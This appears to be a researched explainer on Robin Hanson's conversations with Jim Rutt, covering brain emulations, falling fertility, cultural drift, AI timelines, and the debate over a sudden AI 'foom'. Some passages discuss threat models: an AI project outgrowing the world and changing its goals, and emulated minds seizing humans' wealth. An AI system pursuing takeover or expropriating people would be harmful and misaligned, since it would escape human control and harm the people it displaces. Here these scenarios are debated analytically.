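# Robin Hanson on The Jim Rutt Show: brain emulations, AI takeoff and the search for aliens

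## What did Robin Hanson discuss on The Jim Rutt Show, and when?

Robin Hanson is an American economist who writes about the long-run future, including how machine minds would affect an economy and why astronomers see no other civilizations. The Jim Rutt Show is an interview podcast about science, technology, politics and social systems. Hanson was the first guest Rutt recorded, in 2019, and he had returned five times by April 2024. Most of their discussion of machine minds and aliens was in the first conversation. The later ones covered topics ranging from pandemic policy to birth rates.

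Hanson came to economics late. According to the career summary in *Existential Hope with Robin Hanson*, he took master's degrees in physics and philosophy at the University of Chicago and spent nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA. Part of that work was in artificial intelligence. He finished a doctorate in social science at Caltech in 1997 and joined George Mason University in 1999. His two books for general readers are *The Age of Em*, about a society of "ems" (computer emulations of particular human brains), and *The Elephant in the Brain*, written with Kevin Simler, about the selfish motives that people hide even from themselves. He also coined "Great Filter" for whatever makes it so rare for dead matter to lead to a civilization visible across space.

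Jim Rutt was a technology executive before he became a podcast host. He told Hanson in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235* that he had built and sold companies, run a public company as chief executive, and twice taken over decaying businesses to turn them around. His academic field, so far as he has one, is evolutionary computation, which improves programs by mutation and selection. He also promotes Game B, a movement that wants to replace present institutions with a network of small self-governing communities. Both interests come up repeatedly when he argues with Hanson.

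Rutt and Hanson met between about 2001 and 2003 through a shared interest in prediction markets, where people trade bets on future events and the price serves as an estimate of how likely each event is. Admiral John Poindexter was then trying to use such a market to estimate terrorist threats for the US government, a plan that ended with his resignation. Rutt recalled in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 213* that he wanted to talk to someone who had studied the idea. Hanson was one of the first academics he could find who had written about it, so Rutt visited him at his office at George Mason.

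### The six episodes

| Date | Episode | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July 2019 | EP2 | *The Age of Em*, the Fermi paradox, hidden motives, politics |
| 9 April 2020 | Extra | COVID-19 strategies |
| 11 August 2020 | Currents 011 | "RightTalkism" |
| 21 October 2020 | Currents 016 | Whether we live in a simulation |
| 5 December 2023 | EP 213 | Declining fertility |
| 17 April 2024 | EP 235 | Cultural drift |

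Rutt recorded Hanson's first episode before any other, but it came out as EP2, which he blames on muddled early production. It runs for 97 minutes. According to the index in The Jim Rutt Show's *EP2 Robin Hanson* (2019), the introduction and *The Age of Em* take 36 minutes, including a dispute over whether ordinary AI software would arrive before emulations. Rates of change take 3 minutes, and the Fermi paradox (the puzzle of why such a vast, old universe shows no sign of other intelligent life) takes 20. The remaining 38 minutes cover *The Elephant in the Brain*, political decision making, and whether to publish tax returns.

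The COVID-19 episode came out in the spring of 2020, while Hanson was campaigning for variolation, the deliberate infection of volunteers with a small dose of the virus. His own press list, *Press/Media on Robin Hanson*, has more than a dozen interviews and debates on the pandemic between late March and the end of May. Three days before the episode, the economist Tyler Cowen, Hanson's colleague at George Mason, had published his reasons for opposing variolation.

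On The Jim Rutt Show's *Currents 011* (2020), Hanson discussed RightTalkism, his name for a fixation on getting people to say the right things rather than changing what they do. According to the episode's outline, the conversation moved from corporate statements and police reform to the wars between Protestants and Catholics, then to ways of fighting RightTalkism.

None of the six episodes is about grabby aliens, Hanson's 2021 model of civilizations that expand fast and visibly change the space they occupy. The model is now among his best-known work, and timing probably explains its absence. The interviews on expansionist aliens in Hanson's press list begin in December 2020, two months after the simulation episode, and all are with other hosts. Rutt did not have him back until the end of 2023, when they discussed birth rates.

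Hanson was not a guest on episodes 236, 237 or 239 to 346 of The Jim Rutt Show. Episode 346 came out in June 2026. Rutt discussed the same themes with other guests: fertility with Malcolm and Simone Collins and why we haven't found aliens with Stephen Webb, both in August 2024, and superhuman AI with Nate Soares in October 2025.

### Falling population and the supply of ideas

A population needs about 2.1 children per woman to replace itself, and one that stays below that level shrinks until something changes or it dies out. Hanson told Rutt that most of the world is already below it, including China, India and the Americas, and that he expects poorer regions to follow as they grow richer. The economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde told the journalist Derek Thompson, in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*, that the world as a whole fell below replacement in 2023.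 He estimates that world population will peak in about 30 years if the trend continues.

Hanson has two evolutionary explanations for the fall. One is that rich people in the past had a real chance at a throne or a similar position, and could gain more descendants in the long run by collecting marks of status than by having many children at once. People judged their chances by their absolute wealth, because average wealth hardly changed. Today almost everyone is rich by that old standard, so almost everyone pursues status as if they had such a chance.

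Hanson is more confident in an explanation based on inheritance. Propertied families with few children could leave more to each child, so small families tended to stay at the top, and everyone below copied them. Rutt objected that only about a fifth of American adults have ever received an inheritance, and that the median is about $10,000. Hanson answered that people copy elites even when it makes little sense for them, and pointed to the drops in fertility that came with radio in India and television in Brazil. Rutt wondered whether television simply takes up people's time, and Hanson granted that this might be part of it. The forecast doesn't depend on either theory, since the decline appears in the data whatever its cause.

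Hanson worries most that innovation will slow. He takes innovation to be roughly proportional to population, so an exponentially shrinking population would produce exponentially fewer new ideas. Once the rate fell to a tenth of its peak, a century would bring as much innovation as a decade did at the peak.

Rutt thought this would only delay progress by a few generations. If population fell from 10 billion to 2 billion over about 150 years, he argued, innovation would drop to a fifth, but growth would still be exponential and would eventually reach any given level.

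Rutt is right only if the population eventually stops falling. His figures imply a decline of about 1.1 percent a year. If knowledge grows by 2 percent a year when population peaks, and that rate then falls in proportion to population, knowledge would still grow by 0.4 percent a year once population levelled off at 2 billion. Rutt would then be right about a delay, although it would be longer than he suggested, because knowledge would take about 170 years to double instead of 35. If population never levels off, the total growth in knowledge is limited. With a starting growth rate *g* and a yearly population decline *d*, knowledge can grow only to e^(*g/d*) times its level at the population peak, which here is about six and a half times. The economist Chad Jones (2022) calls this the "Empty Planet" result, in which living standards stagnate while the population dwindles away.

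Hanson said he knows of no process that would halt the population decline at 2 billion. When Rutt guessed that people in a shrinking society might start having more children, Hanson cited ancient Greece, whose population fell for a long time after about 300 BC without any such rise in births. Rutt countered that fertility rose after the Black Death. Hanson called that rise temporary and said a plague that kills half the people in a few years is a poor model for a slow decline in births. He added that states promote innovation because they fear rivals who innovate more, so as innovation slows everywhere, both that fear and the support for innovation fade. Rutt accepted this.

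Hanson thinks the growth of small, insular religious groups would eventually end the decline. The Amish, a Christian group in the United States that restricts technology, have doubled every 20 years for a century and number over 300,000. Ten more doublings, over two centuries, would make them about 300 million. Hanson thinks insularity is harder to achieve than high fertility, and he sees many Amish rules as ways to stay insular. For example, they use engines on the farm but refuse cars, because cars let people mix with outsiders. Resistance to new technology is a handicap for such groups now, but it would matter little in a world where hardly anything new appears.

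This is a long extrapolation from a small base, and Hanson claimed only that these groups are the best bet. The prediction could fail if the majority suppresses them once they are no longer small and quaint. Hanson noted that the Amish owe their exemptions to American court rulings that could easily have gone the other way. The groups may also assimilate. The Mormons had a distinctive culture and birth rate in 1900, but their church then chose to integrate. Hanson says their birth rate now runs about 20 years behind the national one and is falling just as fast.

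Neither man considered AI in this forecast. That is a large omission, because the supply of ideas would no longer have to follow the number of people if software could do research. Hanson did address AI in a blog post, *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, where his default future is a decline of several centuries, with a pause in innovation, starting in about 40 years. He mentions human-level AI before then only as a slight chance. This fits his estimate in his first conversation with Rutt that AI would take two to four centuries, and it makes the fertility forecast dependent on that timeline.

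### Cultural drift

By April 2024 Hanson had come to see low fertility as a symptom of cultural drift, a wider problem that he thought was harder to fix. He had described it in "Beware Cultural Drift", an essay for the magazine *Quillette*, which he and Rutt discussed on the show.

A culture can change because people have evolved ways of responding to circumstances, such as day and night or the seasons. It can also change through selection, when groups with better habits outlast the others. Hanson calls every other kind of change drift, and says there is no particular reason to expect drift to be adaptive, that is, to help a culture survive and grow. Rutt compared this to his own field, where a program that mutates without selection soon turns to rubbish.

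Cultural selection used to be strong. A few centuries ago the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, most of them close to subsistence and exposed to plague and invasion, so a community that adopted bad habits soon lost out to its neighbours. Nation states then absorbed these local cultures into national ones. Over the last century, Hanson argues, elites everywhere have merged into something close to a single world culture. His examples are how quickly governments converged on the same COVID-19 policies and the near-universal ban on selling organs, where Iran is the one exception he knows of. The few large cultures that remain are rich and mostly at peace, so they can survive serious mistakes for a long time. Meanwhile, their values on work, family and gender are changing faster than ever.

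Large cultures are hard to study, so Hanson looked at firms. The United States has about 100,000 firms with more than 100 employees. Their cultures usually decay, even though managers can dismiss people at will and could make a fortune by preventing it. Industry improves mainly because better firms replace worse ones. Rutt had seen this decay firsthand. In one turnaround he replaced 100 of 110 employees within a year, but traces of the old culture remained among the 400 people who worked there later. Hanson reasons that if managers with that much power mostly fail to stop the decay, nobody is likely to be steering a civilization.

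Rutt doubted that the world is so uniform, given the differences between China, Islam and the West. Hanson replied that fertility is a fair test of how much culture people share, and that it is falling nearly everywhere.

Rutt also objected that some changes are improvements. He had grown up in a neighbourhood where people despised homosexuals, and had watched the hatred fade as people got to know gay colleagues and learned that orientation is largely innate. He saw this as learning, or as a consistent application of the old principle that all are created equal. Hanson said this was an argument from inside a culture. He argued that selection acts on people's deeper values only through what they do, so a new practice derived from a deep value has no record of survival, however good the reasoning, and may or may not work out.

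Hanson argued that a thousand unchecked changes probably add up to harm, though he did not claim to know that any one of them is harmful. His claim that selection has weakened is better supported than his claim of harm, for which there is little measurement apart from fertility itself. He judges harm by whether a culture survives. A change can make life better for the people who live with it and still leave their culture with fewer descendants, so a reader who does not accept that standard can agree with the history without sharing his alarm.

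Hanson did not much like any of the remedies. People could join the insular groups or start new ones, though most such attempts fail. They could also slow cultural change or try to reverse it. A world government could manage culture as executives manage a firm, but it would have no competitors to correct its errors. The world could also allow what Hanson calls deep multiculturalism, in which communities trade with one another but differ on fundamentals such as marriage and gender roles. Rutt preferred this option, which resembles Game B, but was unsure whether human nature would tolerate it. When pressed for a forecast, Hanson said the most likely outcome is that nobody solves the problem and decline continues until poverty, disease or fragmentation brings selection back.

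He did mention two longer-term escapes. Colonies around distant stars would be too far apart to share a culture. Ems or AIs might form separate cultures even on Earth, because to a fast enough mind, a message would take a long time to cross the planet. At the time he doubted that civilization would last long enough to reach either. He has since become a bit more optimistic about drift, provided ems or broadly human-level AI arrive before the present civilization falls. In a later interview, Info-Tech Research Group's *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, he described AI systems as humanity's descendants and still considered cultural evolution a greater danger than technology.

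## What would an economy of emulated minds look like?

In Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016), ems, or emulated human brains, do nearly all the work. In 2019 he summarized the scenario for Rutt, saying that ems take all the humans' jobs and output doubles roughly every month. He told the science journalist John Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that a scenario with at least a one percent chance of happening is worth a book, and that ems meet that standard. He does not present the scenario as the most likely future.

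Making an em would take scans fine enough to show what types of cell a brain contains and how they connect, models of how each type of cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, and cheap parallel computers. In his talk *The Age of Em*, Hanson compared this to moving an old program to a new computer. A programmer could study the program and write a new one that does the same thing, or could write an emulator that makes the new machine behave like the old one, so that the program runs even if nobody understands it. Hanson guesses that all three technologies could be good enough in about a century.

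### Copying, wages and growth

Once an em costs less than a human worker, employers have little reason to hire humans, since an em can do whatever the original person could. They also have little reason to scan many people, because a company with a thousand openings for programmers can copy one outstanding programmer a thousand times. Hanson therefore expects most ems to be copies of the few hundred most productive humans, which would make the typical em about as exceptional as a Nobel laureate or an Olympic champion.

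Even exceptional workers become cheap when anyone can copy them. Employers keep adding ems as long as an em earns more than it costs to run, so competition pushes wages down towards the price of computing hardware, energy and cooling. Hanson calls this a subsistence wage. It is far below what a human needs to live on, so humans can't compete by accepting less pay. He points out that most people before the last few centuries also lived near subsistence, because population growth absorbed any gain in output. Poor ems wouldn't suffer hunger or disease, though, and pleasant virtual surroundings would cost almost nothing.

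Copying also speeds up growth. Factories can already make machines quickly, but extra machines are of limited use without extra people to work with them. If factories could make the workers too, labour and capital could grow together. To estimate how fast, Hanson asked how long today's machine shops and factories take to produce machines equal in quantity, variety and value to their own. His answer is one to three months, as Scott Alexander quotes in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016). Hanson uses a doubling time of one month in the rest of the book.

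Twelve doublings in a year would multiply the economy by 4,096. At today's rate of one doubling every 15 years, the same growth would take 180 years.

### Life at a thousand times human speed

Brain cells work in parallel, so an em with more processors can think faster. Hanson's best estimate is that a typical em would run at 1,000 times human speed and live through about 83 subjective years in a calendar month. He expects it to retire after roughly a subjective century, because minds, like old software, adapt so closely to past conditions that they become hard to retrain. Younger copies would eventually do the job better.

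The economy would therefore double about once in an em's career, whereas it doubles three times in a human career of 45 years. Economic change would seem slower to ems than it does to people now. Travel would also seem very slow, since a one-hour flight would feel like about six weeks. Hanson expects ems to crowd into dense cities and show little interest in space. An em who spent a year traveling to Mars would miss twelve doublings of the economy.

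Hanson describes an em plumber who remembers 20 years of working only two hours a day. Each morning the plumber splits into a thousand copies, each of which does a two-hour job, and only one of them continues to the next day. Hanson predicts that the others would regard their end much as people regard a party they will be too drunk to remember. He argues that ems who hold this view would get more work, so there would be more copies of them, but he does not claim that the view is philosophically correct.

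Hanson expects the era to last only a year or two, which a typical em would experience as one or two thousand years. He does not try to predict what would come next.

### What happens to humans

Humans would all have to retire at once, but they would start out owning all the capital. A $1,000 investment that kept pace with the economy would be worth about $4 million after a year. People who own little besides their ability to work would have no income. Hanson said in his talk that they would starve unless they had arranged insurance or sharing beforehand. He expects some places to manage this and others to fail.

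Ems might be tempted to take what humans own, but Hanson argues that they would have a reason to leave humans alone if both used the same laws and financial institutions. He compares ems to workers today, who don't kill retirees for their property, partly because doing so would threaten institutions that workers rely on too.

The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's at George Mason, criticized this argument in a review for Econlib (2016). He wrote that ems live through millennia in one human year, so even if each generation had only a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human wealth, the chance over a year would be around 40 percent. That figure assumes about a hundred generations a year. At the typical em speed Hanson assumes, with generations of 25 years, there would be 40, and the risk would be about 18 percent a year, which is still very high for people who hope to live for decades.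 Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that he had offered only "a reasonable hope" and could guarantee nothing, especially after the em era ends.

### Why growth might jump

Hanson told Rutt that economic growth has sped up in jumps rather than continuously. Its rate was roughly steady within each era, but faster under farming than under foraging, and much faster since industry took over. Ems or AI could set off another jump.

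He had worked this out in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998). The paper draws mainly on the economic historian Brad De Long's estimates of world output, which Hanson extended back to two million BC. He treated the economy as a mixture of exponential growth modes, each with its own rate, and combined an old mode *x* with a new mode *y* by the formula (x^a + y^a)^(1/a). The larger *a* is, the more abrupt the switch from the old mode to the new one. The best fit had a sharp transition to farming (*a* = 2.4) and a slow one to industry (*a* = 0.094).

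| Growth mode | Doubling time | When it became dominant | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 140 times |

In the table, brain size stands in for growth before there was a human economy. The doubling time for industry is shorter than the observed 15 years because, in this model, the world is still partway through the transition. If the next speed-up is as large as one of the last three, the new doubling time will be between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. Starting from the observed 15 years instead gives three to five weeks, close to the month given in the book.

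Three speed-ups are very few to extrapolate from, and only two of them fall within economic history, because the other compares animal brains with human output. The result also depends on the choice of model. A plain sum of four exponentials fits the data almost as well as the model Hanson preferred, with an average error of 1.8 percent against 1.7, but it allows a next doubling time from 0.05 to 4 years. Hanson also checked what each model would have predicted from data up to 1900. The plain sum predicted that world output would grow 35-fold over the following century, close to the actual 37-fold, while his preferred model predicted only 22-fold.

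The data for early periods are mostly population estimates converted into output, and Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, asks how anyone could know such figures for 5000 BC. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky adds that the record could reflect continuous acceleration instead of separate modes. Hanson's paper has some evidence against the simplest version of that idea, a smooth curve, which fits much worse and reaches infinite output in 2004. Even so, in the abstract of a later version of *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, he wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a much faster mode within a century.

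The history makes another jump plausible, but it is weak evidence of how large the jump would be. The estimate of one month depends more on how fast factories could reproduce themselves. Caplan called monthly doubling the book's "single craziest claim". He argued that zoning rules, scarce resources and any task that ems do badly would hold growth back, and said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the current growth rate.

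Hanson answered that similar obstacles had delayed farming and industry but not stopped them, and that a city or nation that removed the obstacles might soon dominate the world. In *Caplan Debate Status*, on Overcoming Bias, he added that Caplan seemed to accept that standard growth models predict far faster growth once factories can make substitutes for workers.

Hanson's reply shows that societies can overcome bottlenecks, but not that they can do it within weeks. Farming societies had centuries to adapt during a single doubling. If an essential mine or power station takes three years to build, it will limit growth however fast the ems think. Caplan's estimate implies a doubling time of at least seven or eight years, which seems too long for an economy that can copy its best workers. Even with a doubling time of one year, twelve times as long as Hanson's, the economy would grow 15 times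 as fast as it does today.

### How much detail an emulation needs

Rutt doubted that anyone could build an em soon, because nobody knows how much detail the model must include. The model might need only the types of neurons, the wiring between them and the synapses where they exchange signals. The task would be much harder if the model also needed the chemical marks that regulate each neuron's genes, or the internal state of every synapse.

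Hanson replied that the brain is a signal-processing system, and such systems generally keep their signals partly separate from everything else, as insulation does for a wire. He argued that much of what happens inside a brain cell should likewise be upkeep that a model can ignore. Rutt objected that evolution, unlike an engineer, tangles different levels together, so a small change in metabolism can make the whole system fail. Hanson pointed out that the body's organs are roughly independent of one another, but conceded that the details that matter "could be a lot".

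His argument is a good reason to expect that some details don't matter, but it doesn't show which ones, and neuroscientists can't yet tell either. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a central unresolved question. The details in question that it lists include glial cells (brain cells other than neurons) and neuromodulators (chemicals that change how whole circuits respond).

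They also define emulation more strictly than Hanson does. He asks that a model give the same outputs as the brain for the same inputs, while they require it to reproduce the internal causes of those outputs. In their example, a language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer well, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. Hanson's economy needs ems that can handle new problems as the original person would, so in practice it probably needs the stricter kind.

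### Brain mapping and emulation in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have complete wiring diagrams only for small animals. In September 2026 a team led by the Janelia Research Campus published one for the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly, with more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. It has more neurons than any other brain map, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain*. MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* reports that the map took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, even with AI doing part of the tracing.

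Maps of mammal brains cover a far smaller share of the whole brain. In 2025 the largest dense map of mouse brain covered a cubic millimetre, about 0.2 percent of the brain, with roughly 120,000 neurons. A human sample of about the same size is 0.00007 percent of a brain, and researchers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 for recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 each, mapping the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost more than $8 trillion, and mammalian neurons are harder to trace. The images would take up 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes before compression.

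Cell models are a harder problem, because a wiring diagram does not show how strongly each neuron responds to its inputs. Researchers need recordings of living brains to measure this, and nobody has captured every electrical spike from even 90 percent of an animal's neurons at once. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recording to lag behind mapping for the foreseeable future.

A simulated fly shows how much behavior a wiring diagram can reproduce without such recordings. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a model of 139,255 fly neurons to a simulated body, which walked, turned and groomed itself. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the simulated fly cannot form memories because the model has no rules for changing the connections between neurons. This is a serious gap, since ems would have to keep learning throughout a subjective century of work.

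Computers are closer to being ready. Large clusters of graphics chips have run simulations approaching the scale of a human brain, though with greatly simplified neurons. The main limits are now memory and the speed of communication between chips.

Stanford researchers plan to build a "digital twin" of the human brain from data they will collect over five years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether the twin is feasible or useful. Even if they succeed, a model trained on brain data need not be a working copy of any particular person.

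Hanson told Rutt that ems mostly require scaling up things people already know how to do. That fairly describes scanning and computing, but it fits cell models less well because inferring what a neuron does from its structure is still unsolved.

Alexander had criticised Hanson's forecast of a century on similar grounds. He complained that Hanson dismissed surveys of AI researchers but accepted the hopes of a few futurists about brain emulation, apparently without asking a single neuroscientist. He also thought that copying biology is usually harder than designing something new, and gave the example of aeroplanes, which don't flap their wings. In 2016, he wrote, emulation researchers were still struggling to make a simulated worm wriggle. That example is now out of date, since models of worms and flies reproduce some basic behaviour, but his complaint about the forecast still stands. Hanson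 replied in *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that he claims less expertise on how likely ems are than on what would follow from them.

### Would ems stay human?

In much of the book, Hanson infers how ems would behave from how people behave now. He justifies this by assuming that owners could copy, pause or speed up their ems but barely edit them. Alexander and Caplan argued that competition would soon make ems so unlike people that this inference would fail.

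Alexander worried about the editing of em minds. The book allows for small adjustments, and he expected employers to use them to suppress sexual desire, keep workers permanently focused and perhaps control their sense of reward. The ems who remained would want only to do their tasks. Hanson replied that this underrates how useful ordinary human behaviour is. He said workers who take breaks get more done, wandering minds notice hidden problems and opportunities, and friendships help people get things done at work.

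Hanson is probably right about the first ems, since nobody would yet know which parts of a mind they could safely remove. His case weakens with time, because employers could test changes on thousands of identical copies and restore any that went wrong. Fast ems would have a thousand subjective years for such research in one calendar year. Hanson declined to offer long-term assurances.

Caplan thought selection alone would be enough. He expected employers to copy the most docile workaholics they could find and treat them as slaves, using pain if necessary. He cited Stalin's nuclear scientists, who worked under threat of execution and still built a bomb. Hanson answered that threats work best for routine physical labour, and that the few hundred most productive people alive today are not motivated by fear of pain. He also noted that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people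 scanned would either expect good treatment as ems or die against their will.

The Soviet example shows that coercion can produce skilled work, but not that it produces more than pay and ambition do. Caplan's stronger point is that if courts did not regard ems as people, owners could try slavery wherever they thought it profitable, and little in the economics of copying would stop them.

Hanson challenged Caplan to check five random pages of the book against his own view of ems. Caplan judged 80 percent of the material wrong. Hanson went through the same objections and put the figure at 63 percent, about half of it due to Caplan's assumption that ems would be like robots.

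## Would AI software come before emulations, and would it advance suddenly?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is software that can do roughly all the mental work humans do. If it arrives before ems, there may be little reason to build them. In 2019, Hanson forecast that ems would come first, while Rutt thought AGI would. They also discussed whether AI might go from human level to far beyond it within hours, days or weeks, known as a fast takeoff or "foom".

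### The 2019 forecasts

On The Jim Rutt Show, Rutt put AGI 20 to 80 years away, with an average of 50, and admitted that this was mostly a hunch. Hanson based his estimate on asking AI researchers how far their own subfield had come in the past 20 years, as a percentage of the distance to human-level ability. The median answer was 5 to 10 percent, with no noticeable acceleration. At that rate, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years.

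When surveys ask for a date directly, researchers usually say it is 40 or 50 years away. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson explained why he doesn't believe these estimates. Researchers give dates about twice as far off if the question is when most people will lose their jobs rather than when computers will be able to do almost everything. He thinks people are overconfident about anything abstract and distant, and more reliable about what they have seen in their own work.

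His question only partly avoids this problem. Researchers know what their field achieved in 20 years, but to express that as a percentage they must also guess the full distance, which is as abstract as guessing a date. The subfields also may not be independent, since one new technique can improve vision, speech and translation together.

The result also depends heavily on research continuing at a constant pace. If the pace doubled every 20 years, the remaining distance would take about 50 to 70 years instead of 180 to 380. The same survey answers would then support Rutt's forecast.

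### Rutt's case for software

Rutt argued that humans are close to the least intelligent creatures that could count as generally intelligent, because species rarely evolve more ability than they need. People can hold only about seven items in working memory. Software that could hold 100 would find connections within and between texts that no human reader could. Human memories are also unreliable, and people can consciously attend to only one thing at a time. An em would start with all these limits.

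Rutt's second argument came from his experience as an investor. He said software can earn money long before it reaches human level, for example by understanding language well enough to analyse research or write textbooks, while an em is worth little until the whole brain works. Hanson agreed about ems, but replied that most of the money for either technology would come from people who wanted other products along the way. He added that some people might pay for ems as a route to immortality, and Rutt conceded that he hadn't given this enough thought.

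Rutt has been right about the money so far. Benjamin Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026) that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. No comparable market has appeared for partial brain emulations.

Rutt's third point was that ems would mostly talk to one another in human languages, which carry information slowly. He had worked on and off with OpenCog, a project whose designers wanted AI programs to exchange large networks of logical statements directly.

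### Hanson's case for brains

Hanson answered that economists consider what a mind costs as well as how clever it is. A hundred people can do more than one person can, but they cost a hundred times as much. An AI that outperformed an em would not replace it in a job where the em did the same work for less money.

He also thought brains would keep an advantage over ordinary software because the way they evolved made them unusually good at combining many kinds of information. Programmers have plenty of memory, so they can start new code on a blank screen and connect it to old code only where that helps. Evolution couldn't do this, because a brain's hardware and software are the same thing and the skull limits the space. It could add an ability only by reorganizing what was already there, often through abstractions that served several purposes at once. Ordinary software is more modular, but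 it "rots", meaning that each change makes the next one harder, until its owners throw it away and start again.

From this he predicted that software would do the narrow tasks, where using a whole brain is wasteful, and ems would do the broad ones, such as running a company. As long as ems were the best choice for a substantial share of jobs, something like *The Age of Em* would happen within those jobs.

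Rutt thought the rate of improvement would matter more than any starting advantage. A product that doubles in value every three years soon beats one that takes five. Hanson accepted that software had been improving much faster than human workers, but said this would change once ems existed, because they would benefit from cheaper computers and engineers could redesign them.

Rutt also said he had read that a strong chess player working with a program could beat the best programs. Hanson told him that this was ten years out of date and that programs now won without human help. Rutt remarked that this rather supported his own side.

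### Do neural networks learn only one area?

Hanson's prediction assumed that it would be difficult to build software that could do many different things. He told Rutt that neural networks, the programs behind most modern AI, were more modular than people thought. A chess network's inner workings may be tangled and opaque, but it plays only chess, and researchers started each new problem with a blank network.

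That was a fair description of much of the field in 2019, but it doesn't fit today's large language models. Developers train one network on an enormous range of text and then adapt it to many uses. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described one consequence to Rutt in *EP 327* (2025). Many start-ups sold early chatbots specialized for particular kinds of work, but GPT-4, he said, then did better than all of them at their own specialities.

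The models' breadth still has limits. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, training models to follow instructions improved almost everything users asked of them. People in the industry hoped that training on maths and code, where answers are easy to check, would also improve messier work, but during 2025 it became clear that this wasn't happening. Companies also surround models with ordinary software that passes them tasks and checks the results, so some of the modularity Hanson described has survived. But the central part is now a general model, which removes his main reason for reserving the broad jobs for ems.

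Hanson told Info-Tech Research Group in 2026 that there was still a "substantial chance" that ems would come first, though he also feared that the world of his book would arrive later than he had hoped. Researchers are still working on simulated flies, so ems could now come first only if AI software stalled for decades.

### How fast AI has advanced

Such a stall would break sharply from the past two years. FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems with answers a computer can check. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the best score when the forecasting period began was 2 percent, or 24 percent after OpenAI announced its o3 model. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7. On Cybench, a test of computer hacking skills, the forecast was 20 points too low.

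Most forecasts of AI progress that ran into 2026 were too cautious. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Todd reviewed 18 months of predictions and found that the general public and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) had underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

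Models also became able to complete longer tasks. Soares told Rutt in October 2025 that models could handle tasks that take a person thirty minutes but not tasks that take thirty hours. A year later, the best models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

Hanson's survey implies that AI covers only a quarter to half a percent of the distance to AGI each year. AI progress over the last two years is very hard to reconcile with that figure. His estimate of centuries now looks far too long, even though test scores don't measure the distance left to AGI and a model can do very well in mathematics while remaining weak elsewhere.

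### The case against a sudden jump

Hanson's objection to fast takeoff is separate from his timeline, and it has held up better. He told Rutt that a fast takeoff depends on a few simple ideas so powerful that each brings a huge gain and perhaps leads to the next. Innovation has rarely worked like that. It has come through many small advances and a few big ones, which add up to fairly steady progress.

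He gave AI Impacts several examples. The speed and efficiency of the best locomotives rose fairly smoothly from about 1800, and the largest jumps made up a small part of the total gain. Big insights usually need many smaller ones before they work. In academic research, the few most cited papers receive a relatively small fraction of all citations, and this pattern is the same in every field. He agreed that AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, was a lump, but said it was no larger than others in 70 years of computing.

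Lumpiness also affects how much warning people would get. If AGI depends on one discovery that should take about 200 years to find, it has about a half-percent chance of arriving in any given year. AGI is much less likely to arrive next year if it needs thousands of small advances, and people would see it coming.

In 2023 Hanson made a more general argument to Richard Hanania, in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*. He said a large company is already a kind of superintelligence, since it can do far more than any one person. Companies also improve themselves, but none has grown fast enough to take over the world. In the foom scenario, one obscure project outgrows everyone else before they can react, and its goals change completely as it grows. He put the chance of a fast takeoff that ends the world at less than 1 percent.

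The evidence from citations is weaker than it looks, because if every field has the same pattern, it may reflect how academics cite one another more than how discoveries work. The comparison with companies also has a problem, because a company can't copy its best manager or make her think a thousand times faster. Hanson's ems could be copied and run faster, so he already accepts that machine minds could cause extraordinary growth, but he doubts that a single project could keep that growth to itself.

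### Yudkowsky's side

Hanson had debated this in 2008 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who then wrote for the same blog, Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought history was a poor guide because human brains had hardly changed over the period Hanson used. People invented better tools, but the tools did not improve the brains that invented them. An AI that is good at AI research could improve itself, and each improvement might make the next one easier.

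He also pointed to human evolution. Human brains are larger than chimpanzee brains but have broadly the same design, and they evolved in only a few million years. Yet only humans build cities and rockets. If a modest change in brains can make so much difference, a modest change in software might too.

Hanson draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same facts. He told AI Impacts that several modest improvements to the brain made language and culture possible. On The Jim Rutt Show in 2024, he said that humans owe their success less to being clever than to the ability to build on one another's discoveries. On that view, a lone AI would gain much less from being clever than Yudkowsky supposes. But a modern AI doesn't start alone, since it learns from a large part of what humans have written. Hanson's explanation of human success is therefore less reassuring about AI than he thinks.

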